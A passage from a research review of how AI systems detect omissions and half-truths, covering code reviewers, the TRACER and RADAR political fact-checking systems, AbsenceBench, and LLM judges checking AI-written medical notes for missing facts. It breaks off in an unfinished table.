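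Benchmarks show the same trade-off with much lower scores. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which introduces a competing reviewer, reports these results on one test set:

| Reviewer | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.8 Opus | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |

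Precision here is the share of comments that match a known issue, so a real bug missing from the list counts as a false alarm. That probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 1%. No single tool is best. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 tools and found that commenting more aggressively caught more issues but added suggestions that developers ignored. Ten tools could reach the top five, depending on how much weight the ranking gave to detection and to precision.

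Many wrong comments come from missing knowledge. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 32% of the developers studied said incorrect AI feedback could result from the AI not knowing unstated facts about the project, and 28% said it could result from the AI lacking code or documents outside the proposed change. Developers tried to fix this by giving the AI reviewer project-specific instructions and access to more files.

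### Bugs that a reviewer sees and lets through

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well newer models review proposed code fixes. AI agents had written all 90 fixes, which were for Django, a popular web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every fix at three levels of effort and had to accept or reject it. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts code changes through this kind of review, though the results do little to promote it.

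Depending on the model and the effort, the reviewers rejected between 22% and 55% of the wrong fixes and between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. A review cost between 0.2 and 12 cents. Opus, the largest model, rejected 55% of the wrong fixes and 6% of the correct ones at high effort. About one in six Django fixes that pass the usual tests fails the stricter tests. At that rate, about two thirds of Opus's rejections would be right, compared with only 27% for Haiku, the smallest model, at medium effort.

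In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong fix, the reviewer had described the defect that made the fix wrong, so these misses were failures of judgement rather than detection. With more effort, reviewers rejected more fixes, and the additional rejections were mostly for the right reason.

But the reviewer may sometimes have been right to accept the fix. A language model later reviewed the 55 wrong fixes and judged that, for 32 of them, the original request didn't call for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It judged that the request clearly required that behaviour for only six, and Opus at high effort rejected five of those. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and no person checked the model's classifications. Still, the results suggest that code reviewers also face the materiality problem, because they have to decide whether a real shortcoming matters to the person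 who asked for the work.

### How far this carries over to omissions in prose

CriticGPT provides some evidence on texts other than code. McAleese and colleagues ran a version without the search procedure on a large set of ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without any critique, only 6% were rated similarly low.

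The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the person reading it. About three quarters of the flags did not substantially lower the rating. The figure also does not separate omissions from errors. Still, the result shows that training on planted bugs can produce a critic that finds serious problems in other kinds of text.

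CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quoted piece of the answer, so omissions are harder to fit into its format. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its work on code, which focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place.

A more direct test uses the instruction files that tell AI programming agents how to behave in a project. These files are ordinary prose, and no program can check whether a rule is missing. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied how people and AI tools review changes to these files. Missing content was the most common concern among people, appearing in 24.6% of their comments and 5.4% of the AI tools'. In one case, a reviewer asked the change's author to list the prerequisites for running a test.

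The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 of these changes, each with the project's full code base, and counted how many of the human reviewers' concerns they raised:

| Reviewer | All concerns (1,912) | Missing content (648) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The three reviewers together raised only 6.9% of the human concerns. By comparison, Yang and colleagues cite detection rates of 20% to 32% for individual tools in one benchmark of code review, and above 70% for the best tool in another. Most of the human concerns were more than nitpicks. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three reviewers had missed. But the researchers had used such action as one sign that a concern was valid, which raises that share.

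Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the limit lies in the task rather than in any one model. They ran each product's built-in review, and OpenAI designed the Codex reviewer to comment only when it has something important to report. Almost a third of its reviews were under 600 characters. Reviewers also got no credit for pointing out a different but real omission. The test therefore shows that tools built to find bugs rarely identify what people find missing from prose. It doesn't show how the same models would do if they were trained on coverage critiques, as the 2022 model was.

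That model's task was easier than critiquing the unemployment claim would be, though, because the passage it was given contained every fact that a summary lacked.

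## Debate and re-assessment on true but misleading political claims

A politician's claim comes with no source passage to compare it with, so a checker must find the missing fact before deciding whether it matters. Researchers at the National University of Singapore built two systems for such claims. TRACER (2025) re-examines an ordinary claim checker's verdict without using debate, while RADAR (2026) has two models debate the claim in front of a third. The group tested both on the same collection of claims, so we can ask whether debate catches half-truths that a careful single reader would miss.

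### PolitiFact-Hidden

The claims come from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation whose journalists rate claims on a six-step scale that accounts for omissions. A "True" statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, while a "Mostly True" statement is accurate but needs clarification or additional information.

Tang and colleagues gathered 14,994 of these claims into a dataset called PolitiFact-Hidden and merged the six ratings into three labels. The 2,000 test claims date from 2020 to 2025.

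| Label in the dataset | PolitiFact's ratings | Claims in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 93 |
| Half-true | Mostly True, Half True | 406 |
| False | Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | 1,501 |

The line between "half-true" and "false" is debatable. PolitiFact rates a claim "Mostly False" if it has some truth but leaves out crucial facts that would change the picture, which is close to a definition of material omission. Tang and colleagues grouped these claims with the false ones because they took the rating to reflect conflicting evidence. Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) read the same definitions differently when they built an earlier half-truth detector in *Beware of deception*. They counted "Mostly True" as true and grouped "Barely True", PolitiFact's older name for "Mostly False", with the half-truths. Some of the 1,501 "false" claims in PolitiFact-Hidden therefore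 probably mislead by omission, and a system that calls one of them half-true is marked wrong.

The evidence for each claim comes from PolitiFact's article about it. The researchers removed the paragraphs that explain the ruling so that a model couldn't copy the verdict. Using these articles makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because a journalist has already found the relevant facts, including the one the claim leaves out. The system only has to recognise which fact matters.

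### How TRACER re-assesses a verdict

One claim in the test set reads "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills did rise during Obama's presidency, and a claim checker called HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller claims and verifies each, returned the verdict "true". TRACER then works through six steps:

1. Sort the evidence. A small classifier compares each sentence of evidence with the claim and labels it as presented in the claim or hidden. It is right 94% of the time, measured against labels that came mostly from GPT-4o-mini.
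2. Infer the message. A language model states the conclusion that the claim encourages, here that Obama's economic policies were to blame for the higher bills.
3. List the assumptions. The model writes up to three yes-or-no questions that bear on this message and turns them into assumptions. One might be that bills had risen more slowly before Obama took office.
4. Negate each assumption. The model says whether the message would become less likely, more likely or neither if the assumption were false. TRACER keeps only assumptions that make a difference.
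5. Match the facts. For each remaining assumption, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict it. In this case it found that rates had risen significantly faster under Bush.
6. Re-assess. A model reads the first checker's justification together with these facts and chooses a new verdict. If the fifth step finds nothing, the old verdict stands.

TRACER changed the verdict on the utility bills to "half-true".

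The fourth step borrows its notation from the study of cause and effect. If Z is the implied message and A an assumption, the model estimates the sign of

ΔP(Z | do(A = not A))

which is the change in the probability of Z when someone sets A to false and leaves the rest alone. No calculation takes place. The model reads the expression in its prompt and answers with a letter.

Tang and colleagues added TRACER to HiSS and to a plain prompt that asks a model to reason step by step. The table gives the results for the half-true label on the 2,000 test claims. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both P and R are high.

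| Checker | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

HiSS identified about 154 of the 406 half-truths on its own and about 271 with TRACER. Its wrong half-true verdicts also rose, from about 133 to about 219. That is a reasonable trade, since more than half of the additional half-true verdicts were right, but nearly half of all the half-true verdicts with TRACER were still wrong.

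The researchers also ran TRACER on HiSS without the negation step, treating every assumption as important. F1 on half-truths rose by less than a point, to 61.2, but macro-F1 over the three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7 because of additional false positives. The negation step in effect filters out true facts that the claim omits but that don't change its message.

### How RADAR runs a debate

TRACER needs the article's evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, dropped that requirement for RADAR, which has to find its own:

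1. Retrieve. A search program picks the 20 passages closest in meaning to the claim from a collection of 41,952 documents. Some are irrelevant, and the crucial fact may not be among them. Every model in the debate receives the same 20.
2. Open. A model in the role of a Politician builds the strongest case for the claim that the evidence allows. Another, the Scientist, looks for missing context, weak support and selective framing.
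3. Rebut. Each answers the other's opening.
4. Close. Each sums up its position.
5. Judge. A third model reads the claim, the passages and the whole exchange, gives a reason, and picks true, half-true or false.

This differs from the debates that economists and Irving's group analysed. One language model plays all three parts under different instructions, and nobody trains it or rewards it for winning. The opening prompt lets each debater support or oppose the claim, so a Scientist who finds nothing missing can say so. The Judge sees the same passages as the debaters, so they can't introduce new facts and can only change how much weight the Judge gives to each one.

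RADAR can end a debate before the last round. After each round, a program reads off the probabilities that the judging model assigns to its possible answers and computes

s = p(STOP) − p(CONTINUE)

c = the largest of p(true), p(half-true) and p(false)

The debate stops if s ≥ τₛ, meaning the model rates the debate as sufficient, and c ≥ τᵥ, meaning it has settled on a label. The researchers chose the two thresholds on 1,000 separate claims. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, they were τₛ = −0.15 and τᵥ = 0.7.

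Suppose this model gives STOP a probability of 0.45 and CONTINUE 0.55. Then s is −0.10, which meets the first threshold. If the model also gives half-true a probability of 0.75, the debate ends. If it instead gives true 0.5 and half-true 0.4, the debate continues. The second threshold is meant to prevent stopping when the probability is split between verdicts in this way.

With Llama 3 8B, debates stopped after one round on 846 of the 2,000 test claims and after two on another 265. This saved about 15% of the tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's text) without loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, the chosen thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9. Only 107 debates ended early, which saved under 2% of the tokens. The rule therefore offers a modest saving at best. It also doesn't help establish whether an omission is material, since the Judge can be confident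 about a label while mistaking a trivial omission for a serious one.

### The boxer's medal

In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a boxing fan page with nearly 800,000 followers posted that Wladimir Klitschko, a Ukrainian former champion, had auctioned his 1996 Olympic gold medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine, and that the buyer had immediately returned it. McCarthy (2022) reported for PolitiFact, in *Ukrainian boxing star auctioned Olympic gold medal in 2012*, that the story was true but had taken place ten years before the invasion. A boxing website had included the year in a tribute published a few days before the fan page's post, but the posts that followed the tribute left it out, and some commenters mistook the auction for a wartime gesture. PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True".

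Like the claim about unemployment, it would pass a check of every statement in it. Tang and colleagues gave it to three versions of their system:

| Version | What the models made of the date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One model | It wrote that the sale was in 2012 and that no evidence disputed the claim. | True |
| Advocate and critic | The critic objected that the sale came before the war and that linking the two misleads. | True |
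| Politician and Scientist | The Scientist made much the same objection, and the Politician granted that the framing changes how people remember the act. | Half-true |

All three versions had the fact that the claim left out. The single model included the year in its output but still labeled the claim true because nothing contradicted it. In the debate between advocate and critic, the Judge received the right objection and responded that the claim was factually accurate. The first two versions failed to connect the fact to the verdict. Shen's code reviewers had the same weakness when they described a defect and then accepted the fix.

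The Politician's concession may have been decisive, since a judge has little reason to call a claim simply true once its own defender admits that the framing matters. But this is one example, and the researchers chose it to illustrate their system's strength.

### What the extra sensitivity costs

Tang and colleagues published the full counts of right and wrong verdicts for three systems running on Qwen2.5 7B with retrieved evidence. FIRE is a single-agent claim checker that alternates between searching and verifying. D2D is an older debate system in which one side always argues for the claim and the other against it.

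| | FIRE | D2D | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-true claims called half-true (of 406) | 126 (31%) | 175 (43%) | 260 (64%) |
| Half-true claims called true (of 406) | 155 (38%) | 71 (17%) | 45 (11%) |
| True claims called half-true (of 93) | 9 (10%) | 39 (42%) | 31 (33%) |
| True claims called false (of 93) | 11 (12%) | 21 (23%) | 9 (10%) |
| False claims called half-true (of 1,501) | 243 (16%) | 230 (15%) | 251 (17%) |

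RADAR detects half-truths at twice the rate of FIRE and labels far fewer of them true. However, it also labels a third of the true claims half-true, compared with a tenth for FIRE. Since there are only 93 true claims, RADAR's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, but the gap between the two systems is too wide to be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that the critic can raise minor counterpoints to true claims, which push the verdict towards half-true.

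D2D detects fewer misleading claims than RADAR and raises more false alarms. Having two models argue is not enough alone to guarantee a good trade-off between detection and false alarms.

In this test set, 48% of RADAR's half-true verdicts are correct, compared with 33% of FIRE's, so RADAR looks more precise as well as more sensitive, though this comparison depends on the mix of claims. Of RADAR's 282 wrong half-true verdicts, 251 concern false claims and only 31 concern true ones, because the test set contains so few true claims.

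If instead 100 of 1,000 claims were half-true and 900 were true, then at the rates in the table RADAR would flag 64 of the half-truths and 300 of the true claims, a precision of 18%. FIRE would flag 31 and 87, a precision of 26%. RADAR would find about twice as many half-truths, but a reader would have to check 364 warnings instead of 118. The true claims in PolitiFact's archive may be unusually hard, since a journalist thought each of them worth checking. A system might flag everyday true statements less often, but these data don't show whether it would.

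A similar trade appears without any debate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested models on news previews, meaning a headline and its picture, and asked whether the preview misleads by leaving out something in the full article. Their test set has 500 misleading previews and 500 fair ones. Several of the models come in two versions, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

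| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, with reasoning | 76% | 19% |

More reasoning improved the small model's detection about as much as RADAR's debate did, with a similar increase in false alarms. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning versions often treat small, harmless inconsistencies as signs of deception. This suggests that part of RADAR's improvement over FIRE comes from a lower threshold for suspicion, which a developer can get in cheaper ways.

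The large model without reasoning did better than either small version. It caught three quarters of the misleading previews and raised almost no false alarms, so catching more misleading previews doesn't have to mean raising more false alarms. But these rates probably overstate how well the models perform, because Li and colleagues kept only previews on which two other models had agreed, and every model could compare the preview with the full article.

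RADAR is also more expensive than a single checker, though cheaper than the older debate system. The table gives the average number of tokens per claim:

| Model | FIRE | RADAR | D2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 755 | 1,551 | 2,483 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,026 | 1,724 | 3,687 |

RADAR thus uses roughly twice as many tokens as FIRE. The true ratio may differ, because these counts are so low that they probably cover only the text the models write. A commercial provider would also charge for the prompts, which all contain the 20 passages and, later in the debate, the opponent's arguments.

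### How much of this is due to debate?

RADAR differs from FIRE in its prompts as well as its use of debate. RADAR prompts a model to look for missing context, while FIRE kept its original prompts, which its developers wrote with outright falsehoods in mind. A fairer comparison is between RADAR and a single-agent version of it.

With retrieved evidence, debate performs clearly better in this comparison for all three models, each from a different company. F1 on half-truths rises from 41.5 to 56.5 for GPT-4o-mini, from 44.8 to 56.7 for Llama 3 8B, and from 41.1 to 54.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. Overall accuracy rises by 19 points for GPT-4o-mini, 20 for Llama and about 6 for Qwen.

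Other results in the same paper are less favourable to debate, which did no better than careful re-assessment on half-truths. When GPT-4o-mini had the complete evidence from PolitiFact's article, RADAR scored 61.1 on half-truths, and HiSS with TRACER, which involves no adversary, scored 61.5. RADAR was better overall, with a macro-F1 of 70.8 against 65.7.

Tang and colleagues also varied the number of agents on a sample of 150 claims, 50 for each label, using Llama 3 8B:

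| Agents | F1, true | F1, half-true | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 46.8 | 60.2 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 60.1 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 77.7 |

Adding a second agent did not change the score for half-truths, but it raised the score for false claims and lowered the score for true ones. Adding a third, a Journalist who speaks first in each round, cut the score for true claims to 30.0, so adding agents made the system more likely to doubt true claims. With only 150 claims, of which the two-agent debate got 96 right and the single agent 92, differences of a few points mean little. But a gain of 12 to 15 points on half-truths, as in the main test, should still have been visible.

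The mix of claims may explain some of the discrepancy. Three quarters of the claims in the full test set are false, so an agent that often mistakes false claims for half-true ones has low precision on half-truths. The same mistakes lower precision less in the balanced sample. If so, much of the benefit of debate comes from better separating half-truths from falsehoods, which is useful but isn't the same as finding omissions.

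The single-agent version was also a weak baseline. With full evidence, its accuracy was 68.7%, while the plain step-by-step prompt reached 76.3% with the same model and evidence. The gain over the single-agent version therefore overstates what debate adds. The paper doesn't report results with retrieved evidence for either TRACER or the step-by-step prompt, although the comparison would matter most there.

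A debate calls the model many times, but taking a majority vote over many calls to a single agent can also improve accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested this on seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B, one of RADAR's models, a majority vote raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%. The paper concludes that voting accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate.

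*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reached a similar result with small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. But debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and it lost to the vote by 2.3 points on the common-sense questions. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents reread one another's arguments.

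An exception comes from online shopping. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. Debate reached 87.9% accuracy and majority voting 86.7%, each with ten calls to the model, while a single call reached 85.7%. The difference between debate and voting is small, but the task resembles half-truth detection in that the answer isn't written in the text.

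None of these studies settles the question for RADAR. In most of them, the agents have equal roles and the questions have definite answers. Voting corrects errors that a model makes only on some attempts. If a model reliably ignores missing context, as the single agent did with Klitschko's medal, nine copies of the model will probably all ignore it, but a Scientist instructed to look for missing context might not. To find out, researchers would need to run the single agent several times, with the Scientist's instructions and the same total budget as RADAR, and count the votes. Tang and colleagues don't report such a test.

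With Llama 3 8B and retrieved evidence, replacing the Politician and Scientist with a plain advocate and critic lowered macro-F1 from 62.3 to 56.4. This result fits poorly with the theory that opposed interests bring out hidden facts, because the advocate and critic are the more strictly opposed pair. One explanation is that a critic who must attack every claim objects whether or not the claim deserves it, so the objection gives the Judge little information. A Scientist's objection would be more informative because the Scientist is free to agree.

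The wording of the prompts could also explain the result. The Scientist's system prompt includes an instruction to identify "missing context, weak support, or selective framing", while the prompt for the advocate and critic only describes them as critical thinkers in a factual debate. The pairs therefore differ both in what they look for and in how they oppose each other, and the experiment can't separate the two. Anyone building a critic for half-truths should probably add a request for missing context to the prompt before experimenting with debate roles.

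### Errors and missing evidence

The researchers read 50 of RADAR's mistakes. In 28 of them, the system did not apply the claim's exact terms, for instance by overlooking a wrong date, a percentage outside the stated range or a restriction to part of the population. In 15, the meaning of a key term shifted between rounds of the debate. Five were errors about who caused what, such as blaming a national institution for a local decision, and two were of other kinds.

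More than half of these mistakes, then, concern what the claim states, which ordinary claim checking covers. A debate about context can distract a judge from a plain factual error, which is a reason to use the critic alongside a claim checker rather than in place of one. The problem of shifting terms can arise only because the argument runs for several rounds.

RADAR also depends heavily on its search. On the sample of 150 claims, Tang and colleagues varied how many passages the system retrieved:

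| Passages | F1, true | F1, half-true | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 47.8 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| 10 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| 20 | 51.2 | 61.5 | 67.1 |

Performance was still rising at 20 passages, the largest number tested. Scores for true claims fall most when evidence is scarce. With GPT-4o-mini on the full test set, replacing the article's evidence with retrieved passages also hurts true claims more, lowering scores by about 14 points, compared with 5 on half-truths. This is probably because the Scientist can't distinguish a fact that the claim leaves out from support that the search failed to find, so a true claim with poor search results looks like a half-truth.

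In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the value of evidence more generally. They asked 15 models to assign PolitiFact's six ratings to more than 6,000 claims. Without evidence, standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reason at length scored little higher, and one scored lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best models' scores to about 0.9.

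That last figure is weaker evidence of fact-checking ability than it seems, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict. With web search, GPT-4o similarly linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so the models were partly looking up the result in both cases. No such article exists for a new claim that no journalist has examined, so a critic has to find the missing fact in statistics, archives and news reports that don't mention the claim.

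PolitiFact-Hidden shares some of this difficulty, as its evidence also comes from journalists who had already reached a verdict on each claim. A test on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the open web, gives some indication of how much that matters. One of AVeriTeC's labels covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. RADAR's F1 on that label was only 23.8, though this was still higher than D2D's 19.4 and FIRE's 7.3. The label is a poor match for half-truths, however, because it includes claims on which the sources simply disagree.

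The TRACER and RADAR experiments used only small models, which are now old. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B date from 2024, and HiSS ran on the older GPT-3.5. Current models would probably do some of the steps much better. In Yi's tests, Claude Fable 5's statement of the message readers would take away was correct in 97% of cases, so TRACER's second step is close to solved.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did less well at recognising that a claim misleads by omission or selective presentation, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.28. On the few claims that weren't misleading, they scored 0.39 and 0.18, which suggests that newer models, too, tend to treat a sound claim as suspect when they have no evidence to support it.

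## Looking for missing facts in AI-written medical notes

When a system misses an omission in a political claim, it is hard to tell whether it never found the missing fact or found it but failed to treat it as important. In a cleaner test, researchers delete a known part of a complete text and ask a model what is missing. They have done this with poems, code and, most thoroughly, notes from medical consultations.

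### Deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program could solve every task by comparing the two versions line by line.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code changes, where no model did better than 40. Models were much better at spotting additions. All three models tested on poems with Harry Potter lines inserted at the same rate scored about 99, including GPT-4.1-mini, which had scored 30.2 on deleted lines. The task also became harder when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that half-truths may be hard to detect, since they may lack only one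 or two facts.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in its input to one another. For each word, the model forms a query, compares it with the key of each word it can access, and draws information from the words whose keys match best. The model can find an inserted line directly because the line has its own keys, but a deleted line has no keys in the edited copy. To find a deletion, the model has to check each line of the original against the copy and detect that one has no match.

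To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted text. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. No one can use this fix on a real text, because placing a marker requires already knowing about the gap.

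These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But 2026 tests with newer models show a similar gap between additions and omissions, on tasks that don't allow a simple comparison of two versions.

### Notes with one known gap

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The usual automated check is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The paper tests whether such judges detect omissions. It comes from Composo, which builds evaluation tools of this kind. One of the tested judges runs in Composo's own product, and the researchers designed the pipeline they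 recommend. They published their prompts, the test notes and nearly all of the judges' verdicts.

The obvious answer key would have been the notes that clinicians wrote for two public collections of acted and simulated consultations. But when the researchers had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. They therefore built their own key:

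1. List. A model reads the transcript alone and lists the facts that a complete note has to contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three more model calls audit the list.
2. Repair. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the clean note.
3. Locate. Models find every place where the clean note states a chosen fact.
4. Remove. The researchers delete the fact, either everywhere or only from its main place.
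5. Verify. Models from two different companies check that the deletion worked and that the note still reads naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the last step, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a version containing one error. In 298 pairs the error is a missing fact, and in the other 202 it is something added or altered. The main results use 495 pairs, 293 of them omissions. These pairs include only 112 different clean notes because several pairs can share one.

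Fox and colleagues also graded how much each fact mattered. They called a fact critical if losing it could plausibly change what the next clinician does or remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning. They called it supporting if losing it would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models grading without written rules agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given the rules reached 0.66. The models and facts also differed between the two tests, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the results suggest that some of the disagreement about which omissions are material comes from the lack of a stated standard.

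### Ranking a pair and flagging a single note

The study scores judges in two ways. The first, called paired discrimination, measures how often the judge gives a clean note a higher score than its flawed counterpart. A tie counts as half a success, so random guessing would get 0.5. The second is the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on single notes.

A judge can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Suppose it scores the clean version of one consultation's note 9 and the flawed version 8, and scores another consultation's clean version 7 and flawed version 6. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that flags the flawed note scoring 8 also flags the clean note scoring 7. Outside a benchmark there is no clean version to compare with, so only the second measure shows how the judge would perform in ordinary use.

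The researchers built eight simple judges from one GPT-family model by varying what the judge checks, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it runs once or eight times. The judges' paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

That contrast is slightly unfair, because four of the eight judges had instructions to check only whether the transcript supports what is in the note. Nobody had asked them about omissions. The other four also had to check whether anything important was missing:

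| Judge asked about support and completeness | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, one run | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, eight runs | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, one run | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The gap remains large even for judges looking for omissions. They were close to useless on single notes, because two flagged about a third of the clean notes and the other two flagged almost none of the notes, whether or not they had omissions.

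MEDEC, another collection, has errors labeled by physicians and provides an outside check on the first column. The judge in the bottom row scored 0.83 there, so it can also spot wrong statements in notes other than Composo's. MEDEC contains no omissions, and the omission results have no comparable outside check.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Making a judge object more often increases both detection and false alarms, as in the tests on political claims, so a remedy has to do more than that. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy, and none produced a judge that could find omissions while keeping false alarms at or below 10%, the limit they set for practical use.

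Telling the judge to check completeness as well as support had the most visible effect. With a single yes-or-no answer, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge flagged more notes but was not much more accurate at picking out the flawed ones. Replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score lowered both rates. Running the judge eight times and combining the results slightly improved ranking.

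The wording experiment used Composo's own production judge, whose prompt includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% with all three wordings. Even with the added instruction, the judge was still too noisy by the researchers' standard, and its score for ranking pairs was only 0.56.

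Finally, they used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a language model read descriptions of the mistakes and propose a new version, and keeps versions that score better. In one search, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on 47 held-out consultations. Another winning prompt gained 0.4 points on those 47, far less than the variation between repeated runs.

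An earlier search had produced a more interesting prompt, whose main instruction was to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But all the judges in these searches ran with reasoning switched off and could write at most 1,024 tokens, so they had no room to follow that instruction.

### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" is an open question. The judge must think of a fact, remember whether the note contains it, decide whether it matters, and choose when to stop looking. "Does the note say that the patient is allergic to clindamycin?" is a closed question about one fact, and the model can answer it by looking for matching text. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the first question into a series of the second kind:

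1. Extract. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Audit. Another model drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. Check. The judge says for each fact whether it is fully present, partly present or absent in the note. Any fact called absent gets a second look.
4. Decide. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

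Fox and colleagues credit the idea of using a list of facts to measure omissions to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries. Their own work shows how much this approach helps a judge and which parts of it matter.

On 151 pairs that weren't used in the prompt searches, a plain judge that gave one score averaged 0.57 on omissions. The same judge, still giving one score, reached 0.63 when its prompt included the pipeline's list of facts. A version of the pipeline without the audit, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. So most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts and the rest from the list, although the 0.63 comes from a single run. Splitting the judgement into general criteria instead of facts didn't have this effect. G-Eval, which scores a text on several named qualities, reached only 0.57 on the full set.

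The last step, combining the verdicts, also made a large difference. When each method flagged 2.1% of clean notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6%. One missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than three points, which makes a single omission hard to detect. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

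The rule depends heavily on the severity grades. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, mostly over trivial omissions, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

The second successful method was the prompt from the earlier search, run again with reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens. It does everything in one call and gives a score. Clean notes nearly always got exactly 10, so the researchers flagged anything lower. On the full set the two methods compare as follows:

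| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
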